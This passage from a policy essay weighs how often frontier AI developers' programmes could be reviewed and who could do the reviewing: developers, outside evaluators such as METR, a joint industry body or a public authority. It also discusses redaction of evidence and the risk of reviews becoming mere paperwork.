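The main objection to a programme-level review is that it would be too slow. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that 1,276 US impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from the first formal notice to the final decision, with a median of 3.5. The quickest quarter took less than 2.2 years and the slowest quarter more than six. Since 2023 the law has set a general limit of two years, which agencies can extend.

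If OpenAI kept releasing models every 76 days, the interval between its last two Astra releases, it would release about 17 during the median review and nine or ten within the new limit. A conventional impact statement on its programme would therefore come too late to inform most of the decisions it was meant for.

But the length of impact statements is a poor guide to how long a review of AI must take. Agencies have to consult the public and other bodies, and often write at great length because they expect lawsuits. METR's second check used about eleven weeks of Anthropic's data, roughly the time between the two Astra releases. The check examined only one risk at one company, but a later review could reuse most of that work. A programme also changes direction less often than it releases a new model.

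The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment supported by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025. By October its editors had decided that an annual report was too slow and had begun to publish shorter updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on one very hard set of expert questions had risen from about 5 to 25 percent that year. A developer could follow the same pattern, with a full review once a year, a page of changes every quarter, and an extra review when a trigger required one.

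If a developer thinks a later stage is still too uncertain to review, it can explain why in writing each quarter, as Wright wanted agencies to do perhaps once a year. It can also state the figure at which it would begin the review. Readers could then see whether the developer began the review at that figure or raised the figure as its models approached it.

### The risk of paperwork

Frequent reviews can become routine. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that exist only to confirm what a company has already decided. Short deadlines can also damage quality. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. The policy behind the reviews can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February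 and early July 2026, and readers would struggle to follow a programme that changes its rules more often than it publishes reports.

Each review could begin by comparing the previous review's forecast ranges with what actually happened, so that a developer that repeatedly underestimated its models would have to say so. Reviewers could also name one decision that their findings might change, such as a computing contract or the internal use of a model. If the findings could not change any decision, the review would only be paperwork, and the developer might as well publish its data instead.

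### Who should do the reviewing?

The developer has to write most of the review because nobody else knows its plans, but it also has the strongest reason to favour them. It can reduce this problem by assigning sceptical staff to attack the review, though those staff still depend on the developer for their pay and promotion.

Outside evaluators with inside access can correct some of that bias, as METR did, but the terms of their access matter a great deal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the spring review, although it did not. In November it could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

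Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that withholding what drives the acceleration makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing this information would hurt the company commercially and could show others how to go faster. The safety concern is serious, but a developer could use the same argument to hide almost anything important about a later stage. METR's independence also has limits. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that access.

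Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give all three the same review format and triggers, assess risks that build up across companies, and test a developer's claim that slowing down would only help its competitors. But the companies would be founding the body that sets their standards, and it is not yet clear whether the body could see their plans or require any of them to change course.

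A public authority could demand documents, keep them confidential and hold companies to a schedule they had not chosen. It would also have a better claim than any company to decide how much risk other people should bear. But it would have to compete with developers for scarce experts, and it might work too slowly. Being public would not make it impartial either, since the Atomic Energy Commission was a public body that both promoted the breeder reactor and assessed it.

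The best arrangement would probably combine these reviewers. The developer would write the review, evaluators it could not dismiss would check it against internal data, and a public authority separate from any agency that promotes AI would receive the unredacted version. This would answer McCandlish's worry about helping competitors without letting the company choose which evidence its evaluators may use. The authority would need at least the power to order a revision when a trigger is met, because the developer is least likely to reopen its plan just after new evidence has made it look dangerous.
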